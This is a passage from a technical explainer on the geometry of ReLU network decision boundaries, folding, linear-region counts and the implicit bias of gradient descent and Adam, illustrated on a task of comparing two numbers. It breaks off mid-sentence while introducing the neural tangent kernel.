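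The comparison task needs the opposite arrangement. If all twelve units of a hidden layer have weights proportional to (1, −1) and no bias, their lines all lie on the diagonal, and the plane has two regions instead of 79. The score is p(x − y) on one side and q(x − y) on the other. If p and q are both positive, the boundary is exactly the diagonal for numbers of any size, even if p and q differ. If the units have different biases, their lines are parallel and cut the plane into 13 strips. The score still depends only on x − y, as in the Neural Status Register, so any boundary is parallel to the diagonal and has no slope error.

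### Folding by depth

Units in a second hidden layer take the first layer's outputs as input. Within one first-layer region those outputs are linear in x and y, so a second-layer unit's line is straight there, but it can bend where it crosses a first-layer line. In *GINN*, Darlow and Storkey (2018) drew these lines while a network trained. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was trained to predict, from a pixel's coordinates, whether that pixel was black or white in a picture of a bottle. The first layer's lines stayed straight, and the later layers' lines bent where they crossed them. Early in training the lines mostly moved sideways, because the biases changed before the weights did, and they tilted later. Some units ended up with nearly identical lines, which leaves fewer regions than the number of units allows.

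Montúfar and colleagues describe the effect of depth as folding. Two units can compute |x − y| = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x), which gives (3, 5) and (5, 3) the same value, just as folding a sheet of paper along the diagonal would put one point on top of the other. A single threshold on this value separates pairs of equal integers from pairs of unequal ones, which no half-plane in the original input space can do. The two-unit solution to XOR works the same way.

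Repeating a fold in successive layers multiplies the number of folds. The function max(0, 2z) − max(0, 4z − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1. Applying it k times gives 2^(k−1) peaks, with only two units per layer. A threshold strictly between 0 and 1 in the last layer then marks off a separate interval around each peak.

In *Origami in N dimensions*, Keup and Helias (2022) argue that folding is the main way networks make classes linearly separable. The output layer can only divide the last hidden layer's outputs with hyperplanes, so the earlier layers have to make the classes separable that way. A weighted sum alone cannot do this because it keeps straight lines straight. But if a layer has more units than the data have dimensions, its ReLUs can bend the data into the unused dimensions.

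The triangle network does this in three-dimensional space, where its hidden layer sends each input (x, y) to the point (h₁, h₂, h₃). The whole triangle collapses to (0, 0, 0), every other input lands somewhere else, and the plane h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 1 separates the two classes. Keup and Helias trained three hidden units on a similar problem, a disc of one class surrounded by the other. The network classified all the inner points and 96.8% of the outer ones correctly, with a boundary shaped like a rounded triangle. They draw an analogy between this process and the fold-and-cut theorem of 1998, which shows that one straight cut can separate shapes drawn on a sheet of paper after suitable folding. They leave open whether a version of the theorem for many dimensions could explain what networks can represent.

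Keup and Helias's evidence from a larger task is indirect. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units to classify poker hands from ten numbers, a task on which a linear classifier does little better than chance. As folding predicts, the data spread into many more dimensions as they passed through the layers. Keup and Helias also expected a useful fold to lie inside some classes, so that each of those classes would give the folding unit two clusters of inputs, one on each side of zero. Switching off ten units with strongly two-peaked inputs reduced accuracy much more than switching off ten others.

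The comparison task needs no folding. A fold along the diagonal would map (3, 5) and (5, 3) to the same point, even though they have opposite labels, and no later layer could tell them apart.

### How many regions networks use

Montúfar and colleagues used folding to prove that deep networks can have enormous numbers of regions. With d inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, where n is at least d, the maximum is at least

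⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [(n choose 0) + (n choose 1) + … + (n choose d)]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, this is about 35 million. The same 96 units in a single layer give at most 4,657 regions. At any depth, N units cannot produce more than 2^N regions, because each region corresponds to a different set of units being on.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) tightened these bounds and gave a method for counting a network's regions exactly. The new bounds indicate that depth can raise the maximum number of regions only if the network has more units than inputs. With fewer units than inputs, one layer can already reach 2^N regions.

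These results describe the best possible weights. Montúfar and colleagues noted that such networks are not isolated cases, because sufficiently small changes to the weights preserve all the regions, but they may be very rare. One known construction produces a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 units. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its weights and biases in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), few of the pieces remained.

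Hanin and Rolnick then counted regions in ordinary networks trained on MNIST digits. Before training, the number of regions along a line through the origin and a training image was about equal to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed close to its starting value throughout.

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) predicted that a network with n hidden units divides a plane into about n²/2 regions, whatever its depth. Their test network had two inputs and three layers of 32 units, so the prediction was 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, close to the maximum for a single layer of 96 units. They trained it to memorise random labels for random points, a task where extra regions should help. The number of regions grew by only a small factor and stayed far below the 35 million that the same network could have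 with the right weights.

They explain this by considering a single unit, which can create many regions only if its input crosses zero many times. The input must either swing up and down over a wide range or make small swings within a narrow range that the bias happens to match. Random initial weights rarely produce either condition, and gradient descent seems to have difficulty reaching either.

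More recent work also finds that training does not steadily add pieces. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the curve x² between −3 and 3 with one hidden layer of 12 ReLUs. Increasing the training points from 5 to 150 reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the bends better. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) reports that networks use fewer of their linear regions as the task becomes more complex.

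The number of regions is only a loose guide to the shape of the decision boundary, because the boundary may pass through few of them and may barely change direction where it crosses a unit's line.

### Boundaries measured in image classifiers

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundaries of image classifiers directly. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the predicted class. They then looked for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions.

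The boundary was close to the images in many directions, and its distance increased slowly from one direction to the next. Pixel values in these images range from 0 to 1. In an ordinarily trained network, a change of total length 0.5 along the tenth direction reduced accuracy from 95% to zero. In a comparison network with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, a change of the same length along that network's own tenth direction reduced accuracy only from 90.8% to 87.2%.

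Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary curves. They replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function, since a ReLU boundary is flat except at its bends, where curvature is undefined. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. The training method affected both distance and curvature more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

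Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated the boundary's total area, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, by sampling points at random and recording the share that lay within a small distance of the boundary. This share is roughly proportional to the boundary's area. For convolutional networks, the usual design for images, higher accuracy was associated with a smaller boundary on all three image collections tested. For fully connected networks, the relationship varied between tasks.

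All these measurements use images whose pixel values cannot exceed 1, so they don't directly describe inputs a thousand times larger than the training data. The boundary of a ReLU network becomes much simpler at that distance.

### Far from the data, direction determines the class

For any positive c, max(0, cz) = c × max(0, z). Suppose that every bias in a ReLU network is zero, including the constant in its score. Multiplying the input by c then multiplies the first layer's outputs by c, which does the same to the next layer's outputs and finally to the score:

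f(cx) = c f(x)

In a ReLU network without biases, the sign of the score, and hence the class, depends only on the input's direction from the origin. The network's activation regions are cones, which in two dimensions are wedges with their tips at the origin.

Networks with biases approach the same behaviour at large distances. Hanin and Rolnick use the fact that multiplying the input by t has the same effect as dividing every bias by t and then multiplying the score by t. For a point tv at distance t in direction v, this gives

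f(tv)/t = (score at v with every bias divided by t) → f₀(v) as t → ∞

where f₀ is the score of the same network with all biases set to zero.

In a network with one hidden layer, removing a bias bᵢ changes unit i's output by at most |bᵢ|, so f(tv) differs from t f₀(v) by at most K = |a₀| + Σ |aᵢ||bᵢ|. Once t is larger than K/|f₀(v)|, the score has the same sign as f₀(v), and every point further along that ray is assigned to the same class. Deeper networks obey a similar bound with a larger K. The score also grows in proportion to t, so the network's confidence increases with distance whether or not the classification is correct.

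In the triangle network, K = 11 and f₀ is negative in every direction, so the network classifies every point far enough away as outside the triangle. Along the positive x-axis f₀ is −1, so the bound is 11, and the decision boundary crosses the axis at x = 11.

For a layer of 12 units, only the 24 unbounded regions remain at large distances. Far enough in direction v, unit i is on if wᵢ·v is positive and off if it is negative. Each unbounded region therefore corresponds to one way of labelling the twelve weight vectors by sign, and Cover's formula for the number of such labellings also gives C(12, 2) = 24. Hanin and Rolnick plotted the regions of a network that started training with very small biases. Outside a small radius around the origin, all the regions were infinite and close to conical. That radius grew as training increased the biases.

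GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in language models, approaches zero for large negative inputs and a straight line for large positive ones. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of 64 GELU units on x² between −3 and 3. At x = 200 and x = −200, where x² is 40,000, the network returned 1,100 and 1,180 because its output had become linear in both directions.

A sigmoid unit's output approaches 0 or 1 instead, so the score far out in direction v approaches a₀ plus the sum of aᵢ over the units for which wᵢ·v is positive. Faber and Wattenhofer's plain network had 20 sigmoid units, so its score at large distances is nearly constant within each of at most 40 wedges, except in narrow strips along the units' lines. If two numbers differ by at most 5, both orderings of the pair will usually fall in the same wedge and receive the same answer. The network can still compare them only if some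 unit's line stays close to the diagonal, which explains why its answers became constant from about 10⁵ onward.

### Why the diagonal is the exception

Direction determines the class only where f₀(v) is not zero. Suppose a ReLU network answers the comparison task correctly far out in every direction off the diagonal. Then f₀ cannot be negative where x is greater than y, or positive where x is smaller. Since f₀ changes continuously with direction, it must be zero in the direction (1, 1). The leading term therefore vanishes along the diagonal, and the answers for near-diagonal pairs depend on the remaining terms.

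A ReLU network that computes x − y exactly for all numbers does not need its biases. *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) notes that if a ReLU network's score satisfies f(cx) = c f(x), setting all its biases to zero leaves the score unchanged, and x − y satisfies this condition.

Training rarely makes f₀(1, 1) exactly zero. Far out near the diagonal, the score usually follows a single formula, px − qy + r, so f₀(1, 1) = p − q. The boundary there is the line x = (q/p)y − r/p, with a slope error of q/p − 1 and an offset error of r/p. The one-line model therefore describes the outermost piece of the boundary, which also eventually fails on consecutive integers.

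Since the boundary is a chain of pieces, its outermost piece can have a different slope from the piece inside the training range. Its two ends can also differ from each other, so a network that compares large positive numbers well may compare large negative ones badly. A small network with three hidden units shows how accuracy inside the training range can mislead. Let the score be

(x − y) − ½ max(0, x − 0.999y − 1)

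where two units compute x − y and the third computes the last term. This network classifies all 9,900 training pairs from 0 to 99 correctly. For positive numbers up to 1,000, its boundary is exactly the diagonal. At (1,000, 1,000) the boundary crosses the third unit's line and bends, and from there it follows x = 1.001y − 1. The network still answers correctly for consecutive integers up to about 2,000, but beyond that it gets every pair (n + 1, n) wrong. For (10,001, 10,000) the score is −4, although x is greater.

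Bends like this are a particular risk in the comparison task. Units that respond mainly to the difference between x and y have lines nearly parallel to the diagonal, so they cross it far away. For a unit with weights (1, −(1 − δ)) and bias −b, the line crosses the diagonal at x = y = b/δ. With b = 1, reducing δ from 0.001 to 0.0001 moves the bend from 1,000 to 10,000. As the line gets closer to parallel, the bend becomes smaller but moves further from the training data, so a test must use larger numbers to detect it.

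## Why training often settles on a single straight boundary

A network with twelve hidden units could bend its boundary many times and still fit every training pair. Yet the slope errors of Faber and Wattenhofer's plain networks seemed to be about a hundred times smaller than their data required. This extra precision probably comes from implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to pick certain solutions among the many that fit the data. This tendency can be described exactly when the score is a weighted sum.

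### The line that gradient descent approaches

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if two classes are linearly separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the max-margin boundary, the separating hyperplane with the largest margin. After T steps the weights are

w(T) = ŵ log T + ρ(T)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of the correct sign and of size at least 1. A point's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of w, so the shortest such vector has the largest margin. For almost all data sets, the remainder ρ(T) stays bounded. The starting weights and the step size (if it is small enough) affect only ρ, so their influence on the boundary's direction fades.

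The nearest examples come to dominate the updates because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. Once an example with label t and score s is well on the correct side, the factor that scales its update is close to e^(−ts). Suppose two examples have correct scores of 1 and 2. The nearer one contributes about 2.7 times as strongly as the other. When the weight vector has grown ten times longer, the scores are 10 and 20, and the nearer example contributes about 22,000 times as strongly. Late in training, the weight vector therefore becomes a positive combination of the nearest examples alone, which is the condition that identifies the max-margin solution.

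The exponential also slows the process. Each step lengthens the weights by an amount proportional to e^(−s), where s is now the score of the nearest examples, so s grows only like log T. In general ρ does not shrink, so the error in the boundary's direction falls as 1/log T. The loss falls much faster, as 1/T.

The four pairs from the perceptron example show how slowly training approaches the max-margin boundary. They were (6, 2), where x is greater than y, and (1, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 5), where it is not. With no offset, the max-margin weights are ŵ = (0.4, −0.7), which give (6, 2) a score of 1, (1, 2) a score of −1, and a boundary at x = 1.75y. With a step size of 0.1, Soudry and colleagues' formula for ρ puts the learned line near x = 1.62y after a thousand steps, x = 1.69y after a million and x = 1.72y after a trillion. The remaining error halves each time the number of steps is squared.

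This line is also a poor solution to the comparison task. Its slope error is 0.75, worse than that of either line the perceptron found, even though its margin is larger than the diagonal's (1.24 versus 0.71). A max-margin boundary lies in the middle of the gap the data leave between the classes, and whether the true boundary lies there too depends on the data.

Networks show signs of the same slow drift. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its training error was 0.07% after 400 passes through the data and zero by 2,000. Between 400 and 4,000 passes, the last layer's weights grew by about a third and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. *Position* (2026) cites related evidence from Lyu and Li (2020), who reported that margins kept growing after networks had fitted MNIST and CIFAR images.

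The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that this can help because standard bounds guarantee a low error on new data for classifiers with a large margin. Those bounds assume the new examples come from the training distribution, so they don't cover numbers a hundred times larger than those in training. For the comparison task, symmetry gives a much stronger guarantee.

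### Why swapped pairs force the diagonal

Suppose that whenever the training set contains a pair (x, y) with label t, it also contains (y, x) with label −t. Then the max-margin boundary is exactly the diagonal x = y.

To prove this, let w = (w₁, w₂) and b be the max-margin solution. That is, w is the shortest weight vector for which some offset b gives, for every training example,

t(w₁x + w₂y + b) ≥ 1

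The swapped example is also in the training set, so it obeys the same inequality:

−t(w₁y + w₂x + b) ≥ 1, which is the same as t(−w₂x − w₁y − b) ≥ 1

The weights (−w₂, −w₁) with offset −b therefore also satisfy every constraint, and they have the same length as w. The average of the two solutions satisfies every constraint too, because the constraints are linear. If the two weight vectors were different, their average would be shorter than both, which contradicts the choice of w as the shortest. So the two vectors are the same, and w₁ = −w₂.

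We still need to show that b is zero. Since the weights are the same in both solutions, w works with offset b and with offset −b. The weighted sum w₁x + w₂y must therefore have the correct sign and a size of at least 1 + |b| on every example. If b were not zero, we could shorten w and still satisfy every constraint, so b = 0. The weight w₁ is positive because the score must be positive when x is greater. The score is therefore w₁(x − y), which has no slope or offset error and is correct for numbers of any size.

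Soudry and colleagues point out that if training treats the offset b as one more weight, it minimises w₁² + w₂² + b², which on some data gives a different boundary. This makes no difference here, because swapping the inputs also leaves that sum unchanged, so the averaging argument still works.

The size of the training numbers plays no part in the proof. Even (2, 1) and (1, 2) alone are enough.

The symmetry also removes the long wait. If the weights start at zero, a pair and its swap have scores of equal size and opposite sign, so each gets the same factor in the gradient. Together they move the weights in the direction

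t(x, y) − t(y, x) = t(x − y) × (1, −1)

and their effects on b cancel. When every step uses the whole training set, the boundary is the exact diagonal from the first step onward. From other starting points, write the weights as a(1, −1) + c(1, 1), so that the slope error is about −2c/a. The loss on a pair and its swap is the same for c and −c, and it is lowest at c = 0, so training pushes c towards zero. For the pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2), c eventually shrinks like T⁻⁹, far faster than 1/log T. Training on small random batches disturbs the cancellation, because a pair and its swap may fall into different steps.

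Faber and Wattenhofer's training set was not quite symmetric under swapping x and y, because pairs of equal numbers counted as "not greater". But it was symmetric under replacing (x, y) with (−1 − y, −1 − x), which maps the integers from −10 to 9 onto themselves and leaves the difference x − y, and hence the label, unchanged. The averaging argument again gives w₁ = −w₂, and the max-margin boundary is x = y + ½, which has an offset error of a half but no slope error. The theorem does not cover networks with hidden units like theirs, but the small slope errors of those networks are consistent with it.

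### Building the swap into the data or the network

If the training data contain each pair in only one order, we can add the reversed pairs with the opposite label. For the four perceptron pairs, this swap augmentation moves the max-margin boundary from x = 1.75y to the diagonal x = y. We must know in advance that swapping the inputs reverses the answer, which would be false if, for example, x were in metres and y in feet.

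The alternative is to build the symmetry into the network. Chen and Zhu (2023) proved in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* that a linear network built this way and trained on the original data converges to the same direction as an ordinary linear network trained on the augmented data. Their proof is for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and covers symmetries that preserve lengths and leave the label unchanged, as rotating a picture might. A swap reverses the label, but for a linear score without an offset we can replace each input x with tx and give every example the label +1. The swap then leaves all labels unchanged, so the result still applies.

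For any function g, linear or not, the score

f(x, y) = g(x, y) − g(y, x)

is zero when x = y and changes sign when the inputs change places. The diagonal is therefore always part of the boundary, whatever the weights. If g is the weighted sum px + qy, the score is (p − q)(x − y), the same expression as in the Neural Status Register. If g is a ReLU network, f can bend elsewhere, but the boundary along the diagonal cannot drift away from it with distance.

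Rigutini, Papini and colleagues (2023) build the symmetry in *SortNet* from pairs of hidden units. Each unit has a twin with the weights for x and y exchanged, and the network has two outputs, one for each possible order. They proved that a network restricted in this way can still approximate any function with this symmetry, by taking an ordinary network that approximates half of the function and adding that network's mirror image.

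Antisymmetry does not guarantee the right answer off the diagonal. For example, let

g(x, y) = x − 2 max(0, x − 200)

Up to 200, g(x) = x, so the network classifies every training pair from 0 to 99 correctly. Above 200, g(x) = 400 − x, so the score for two such numbers is y − x. The network therefore gets every pair wrong when both numbers are above 200, although its boundary there is exactly the diagonal.

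Antisymmetry also does not guarantee that the answers are consistent with one another. A network could place x above y, y above z, and z above x. Rigutini and colleagues acknowledge this and tested for it by sorting the same objects with different algorithms and from different starting orders. The results were usually identical, and when they differed, only one to five objects in a thousand changed position.

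Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, rule out such cycles by scoring each input separately and subtracting, so that f(x, y) = g(x) − g(y). If g(x) is at least g(y) and g(y) is at least g(z), then g(x) is at least g(z). For the comparison task, g does not have to be linear. Every answer is correct as long as g is strictly increasing, and errors arise only where it falls or becomes flat. The design also needs fewer training pairs. Each pair needs to appear in only one order, and comparisons between neighbours can fix the order of the whole range, so 99 pairs of consecutive integers could replace the original 9,900.

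Some tasks have cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors, and separate scores cannot represent them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues therefore keep both inputs in g in *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023). They show that the ideal predictor is antisymmetric whenever swapping the two examples and reversing the prediction leaves the loss unchanged. Their network also clips g(x, y) and g(y, x) to a fixed range before subtracting. Clipping suits their theory, which assumes bounded inputs, but it can fail far outside the training range. For instance, if the network has learned g(x, y) = x, both 10,000 and 10,001 may clip to the same value, making the score zero.

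### Hidden layers that end up linear

An ordinary hidden layer has no built-in symmetry, yet training can still lead it to a straight boundary. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, proved this for networks of the form

f(x) = Σ aₖ φ(wₖ·x), with φ(z) = max(z, αz)

where x stands for the whole list of inputs. The function φ is a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope α between 0 and 1 on the negative side where an ordinary ReLU is flat. The network has no biases. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric in the following sense: if x is in the training set with label t, then −x is there with label −t.

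The raw comparison task does not meet this condition because it contains no negative numbers, but it does meet it once we subtract 49.5 from both inputs. Reversing both signs then corresponds to replacing (x, y) with (99 − x, 99 − y), which switches which number is larger and keeps both between 0 and 99.

The first part of the proof shows that the network with the largest margin is linear. Doubling every weight in both layers multiplies the score by four, so a fair comparison divides the smallest correct score by the squared length of all the weights taken together. Take any network that fits the data and give each hidden unit a twin with both signs reversed, −aₖ and −wₖ. The squared length doubles, and the new score is f(x) − f(−x). If every correct score had size at least q before, every one now has size at least 2q, because both x and −x are training examples. The normalised margin therefore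 does not fall. But a unit and its twin together compute

aₖφ(z) − aₖφ(−z) = (1 + α)aₖz

which is linear. So at least one network with the largest margin is linear. Lyu and colleagues show further that all of them are, and that they share the boundary of the max-margin linear classifier.

The same argument gives a weaker result for swapping the two inputs. If each unit's twin has its two input weights exchanged and the sign of its output weight flipped, the new score is f(x, y) − f(y, x). With enough hidden units, some network with the largest margin is then antisymmetric, but it need not be linear.

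The second part of the proof concerns whether training finds this solution. Lyu and Li had already shown that gradient flow on such networks approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Some of those points have bent boundaries and smaller margins, so Lyu and colleagues had to analyze training from the beginning.

They start with very small weights. All scores are then close to zero, so every example has nearly the same influence on the gradient. On symmetric data, each hidden unit changes according to

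dwₖ/dt ≈ aₖm and daₖ/dt ≈ wₖ·m

where t here is time and m is a fixed vector proportional to the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels. The output weight aₖ and the part of wₖ along m reinforce each other and grow exponentially. The part of wₖ at right angles to m hardly changes. After a while, each unit points almost exactly along m or −m, depending on its starting weights. The smaller the starting weights, the longer this phase lasts and the more precise the alignment becomes.

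Units that point in the same direction act like one larger unit, so the network now behaves as if it had only two units. Lyu and colleagues proved that one of these turns towards the max-margin direction and the other towards its opposite, and that the full network follows them. The argument fails if all the units start on the same side, because the network then lacks one of the two directions. For 12 units, the chance of this is 1 in 2,048.

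In the centred comparison task, m is a multiple of (1, −1) because the data are also symmetric under swapping. The early phase therefore turns the units to the correct direction before the network has fitted anything. The theorem is an idealisation, since it assumes infinitely small steps and unlimited training time.

### Three added points

Lyu and colleagues also show how much depends on the symmetry of the data. Take any linearly separable data set, and let u be the direction at right angles to its max-margin boundary and v a direction along it, both of length 1. Add three examples with label +1:

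Hu, εu + Kv and εu − Kv

where H and K are large and ε is small. The first point lies deep inside the positive class and draws the hidden units towards u early in training. The other two lie far out in opposite directions, just beside the line. A boundary that bent away from both of them would have a larger margin than any straight one. With small starting weights, training nevertheless converges to the straight boundary u·x = 0, and the network ends up computing ½φ(u·x), the output of a single leaky ReLU. The chance of this is at least 1 − 2^(−n) for n hidden units.

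Lyu and colleagues rightly present this as a failure of margin maximisation, but it would be a success on the comparison task. The two outer points in that task could be near-diagonal pairs such as (1,000.5, 1,000) and (−1,000, −1,000.5). A boundary that bent away from them would have a larger margin but would misclassify other close pairs, such as (1,000, 1,000.5). If the true rule is a straight line, a straight boundary is better even if its margin is smaller.

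### Other evidence that networks learn linear functions first

Simplicity bias is a bias towards simple functions, often linear ones. Kalimeris and colleagues observed it in 2019 in ordinary training runs. Early in training, a network's predictions closely matched those of the best linear classifier for the task, and the network used more complex features to improve only later. This finding is weaker than what Lyu and colleagues proved, because a network that starts out linear may not stay linear.

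The other theoretical results that Lyu and colleagues discuss differ mainly in their assumptions. Frei and colleagues studied leaky ReLU networks trained on a new example at each step. They showed that, for any data distribution, the network at some early point is nearly as accurate as the best linear classifier. The boundary may still be bent, because this result only concerns accuracy.

Sarussi and colleagues proved that the network converges to a linear classifier if, from some point in training onward, all hidden units agree in sign on each training example. They did not show why training would reach this agreement. Lyu and colleagues' proof does not need to assume it, because the proof includes an early alignment phase.

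Phuong and Lampert studied ordinary ReLU networks through the whole of training and proved that training maximises the margin at any width, though the resulting classifier can be piecewise linear. Their proof assumes that every training example can serve as the weight vector of a perfect separator. The comparison task doesn't meet this condition, even after centring. The pairs (98, 97) and (97, 98) have opposite labels but point in nearly the same direction, so using the first as a weight vector would give both a positive score.

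### What Adam does differently

Most of these results concern gradient descent, but many large networks train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. A weight with a consistently small gradient can then move as fast as one with a large gradient. In a small experiment, Soudry and colleagues stretched one input by a factor of 20 and trained with Adam for two million passes through the data. The weights did not converge to the max-margin direction, whereas weights trained with gradient descent did, with or without momentum.

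Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, identified where Adam goes instead. It maximises the ℓ∞ margin, which measures the size of the weight vector by its largest entry instead of its length. That is, it finds

the largest possible value of the smallest t(w·x), with every weight between −1 and 1

Maximizing the ordinary margin and maximizing the ℓ∞ margin can give different weight directions. If the only training example is (6, 2) with label +1, the ordinary margin gives weights proportional to (3, 1), while the ℓ∞ margin gives weights proportional to (1, 1). Adam also converges faster than gradient descent. With suitably shrinking steps, the gap between its margin and the maximum shrinks at a rate of about T^(−1/3) after T steps, compared with 1/log T for gradient descent.

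For the diagonal, the two margins agree. Take a closest pair (x, y) in a swapped data set, with x − y = g, and add its correct score to that of its swap:

(w₁x + w₂y + b) − (w₁y + w₂x + b) = (w₁ − w₂)g

If every weight is between −1 and 1, this is at most 2g, so the smaller of the two scores is at most g. Both can equal g only if w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b = 0. These weights also give every other pair a correct score of at least g, so they are the unique ℓ∞ solution. The diagonal is therefore the limit for both methods.

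The result for Adam depends on leaving out the small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds in practice to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang and colleagues omit it because few training runs last until gradients are that small. With the constant included, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent and approaches the ordinary max-margin boundary. The result also depends on how training groups the examples. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, using one example per step, provably converges to the ordinary max-margin classifier. On swapped pairs, any of these variations that maximises either of the two margins approaches the same boundary.

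### A straight boundary and a bent one

With hidden units, the two methods can produce boundaries of different shapes. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares them on a task where the best boundary is bent. In one version, the positive class has two round clusters centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative class has one at (−0.375, 0). The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well. The second adds information because points far above or below the axis are more likely to be positive. Away from the clusters, the optimal boundary approaches two straight lines close to 2x₁ + |x₂| = 0.

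Gradient descent aligned nearly all the hidden units of a ReLU network with (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the decision boundary was the straight line x₁ = 0. With Adam, the units aligned with three directions, (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the boundary was bent.

Vasudeva and colleagues proved a version of this for infinitely many examples, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the score. They replaced Adam with its simplest form, which has no memory of past steps and moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient for the second coordinate is small, because the two positive clusters pull in opposite directions. Gradient descent moves that weight only a little, but the sign-based method gives it a full step. Half the units have positive output weights and divide evenly between (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the other half point along (−1, 0). For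 a point just left of the vertical axis and above the horizontal one, the score is

¼(x₁ + x₂) + ½x₁ = ¼(3x₁ + x₂)

so the boundary is 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, between the straight line and the optimum.

With 5,000 training examples, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher, or 0.6 points higher when the clusters were closer together, because few test points lie where the boundaries disagree. The differences in direction matter much more far from the clusters. The straight boundary disagrees with the optimal one in about 15% of directions from the origin, and the sign-based boundary disagrees with it in about 4.5%.

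The contrast was also weaker in some settings. When each cluster shrinks to a single point, gradient descent bends the boundary too. According to the theorem, for the same cluster centres, about 15% of the units trained by gradient descent have slanted directions, compared with 30% for the sign-based method. Training with Adam on batches of 50 examples also produced a less bent boundary than training on the full data set.

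The best boundary for the comparison task is straight, so a tendency to bend would be a disadvantage. But sign-based steps do not always favour bends. When a step increases a hidden unit's weight on x and decreases its weight on y, the weights move exactly along (1, −1), even if the two gradients differ in size. The diagonal boundary needs weights in this direction, so it is one of the boundaries these steps favour.

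Vasudeva and colleagues also tested both methods on data with a spurious feature, an input that matches the label in training but not in general. Networks with a strong simplicity bias can rely on such a feature when it is easier to learn than the true one. In the first test, the training images had a red patch on zeros and a green patch on ones and twos, and the test images had the colours reversed. The Dominoes images combined a photograph of a car or truck, which always matched the label, with a handwritten digit, which matched it 95% of the time. Four standard collections contain similar shortcuts: backgrounds in bird photographs (Waterbirds), gender in portraits that the network classifies by hair colour (CelebA), negation words in pairs of sentences (MultiNLI), and mentions of demographic groups in online comments (CivilComments). The last task used artificial binary inputs, eight of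 which determine the label and one of which matches it 90% of the time. "Worst group" means the accuracy on the subgroup of test examples where the network did worst. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches.

| Data | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured patches | Accuracy with colours reversed | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digits with coloured patches | Agreement with a linear classifier | 95.5% | 84% |
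| Dominoes | Worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes | Worst group after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 43.7% | 69.6% |
| Binary inputs | Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

The patch experiment is the most direct evidence about boundaries, because it compares each network with a linear classifier. The network trained with SGD differed from the linear classifier on only 4.5% of the test images, although its hidden layer allowed a nonlinear boundary. On the binary inputs, Vasudeva and colleagues refitted the last layer to see what each network had learned. For SGD, the correlation was 0.51 with the true rule and 0.78 with the shortcut. For Adam, it was 0.87 with the true rule and 0.36 with the shortcut.

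The standard datasets give more mixed support. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences between Adam and SGD were smaller than the variation between Adam's four runs. Adam's gains on the two language tasks were large, but on CivilComments its average accuracy was also much higher, 83.7% against SGD's 73.0%. SGD may have trained that language model less well, which would lower the model's worst-group accuracy whatever the shape of the boundary. Adam also did not remove the shortcut in Dominoes, where both methods had a worst-group accuracy of at most 0.2% when the digits matched the label 99% of the time.

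## Which training data and which targets allow correct extrapolation

Swapped pairs lead gradient descent to the exact diagonal, but few training sets have that symmetry, and many targets are not half-planes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied the more general case in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* and found that a ReLU network extrapolates well if the target is linear and the training examples cover every direction from the origin. Their proofs rely on a description of training that holds for extremely wide networks.

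### Training with a fixed kernel

The gradient at an input x lists how fast the score at x would change with each weight. A training step on another input x′ moves the weights along the gradient at x′, so it changes the score at x in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, K(x, x′).

In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change. But if the network is extremely wide and its random starting weights have a suitable scale, each weight moves so little that K stays almost constant. Jacot and colleagues described this in 2018 and called the constant function the neural tangent kernel. Training on the squared error then leads to a function of the form

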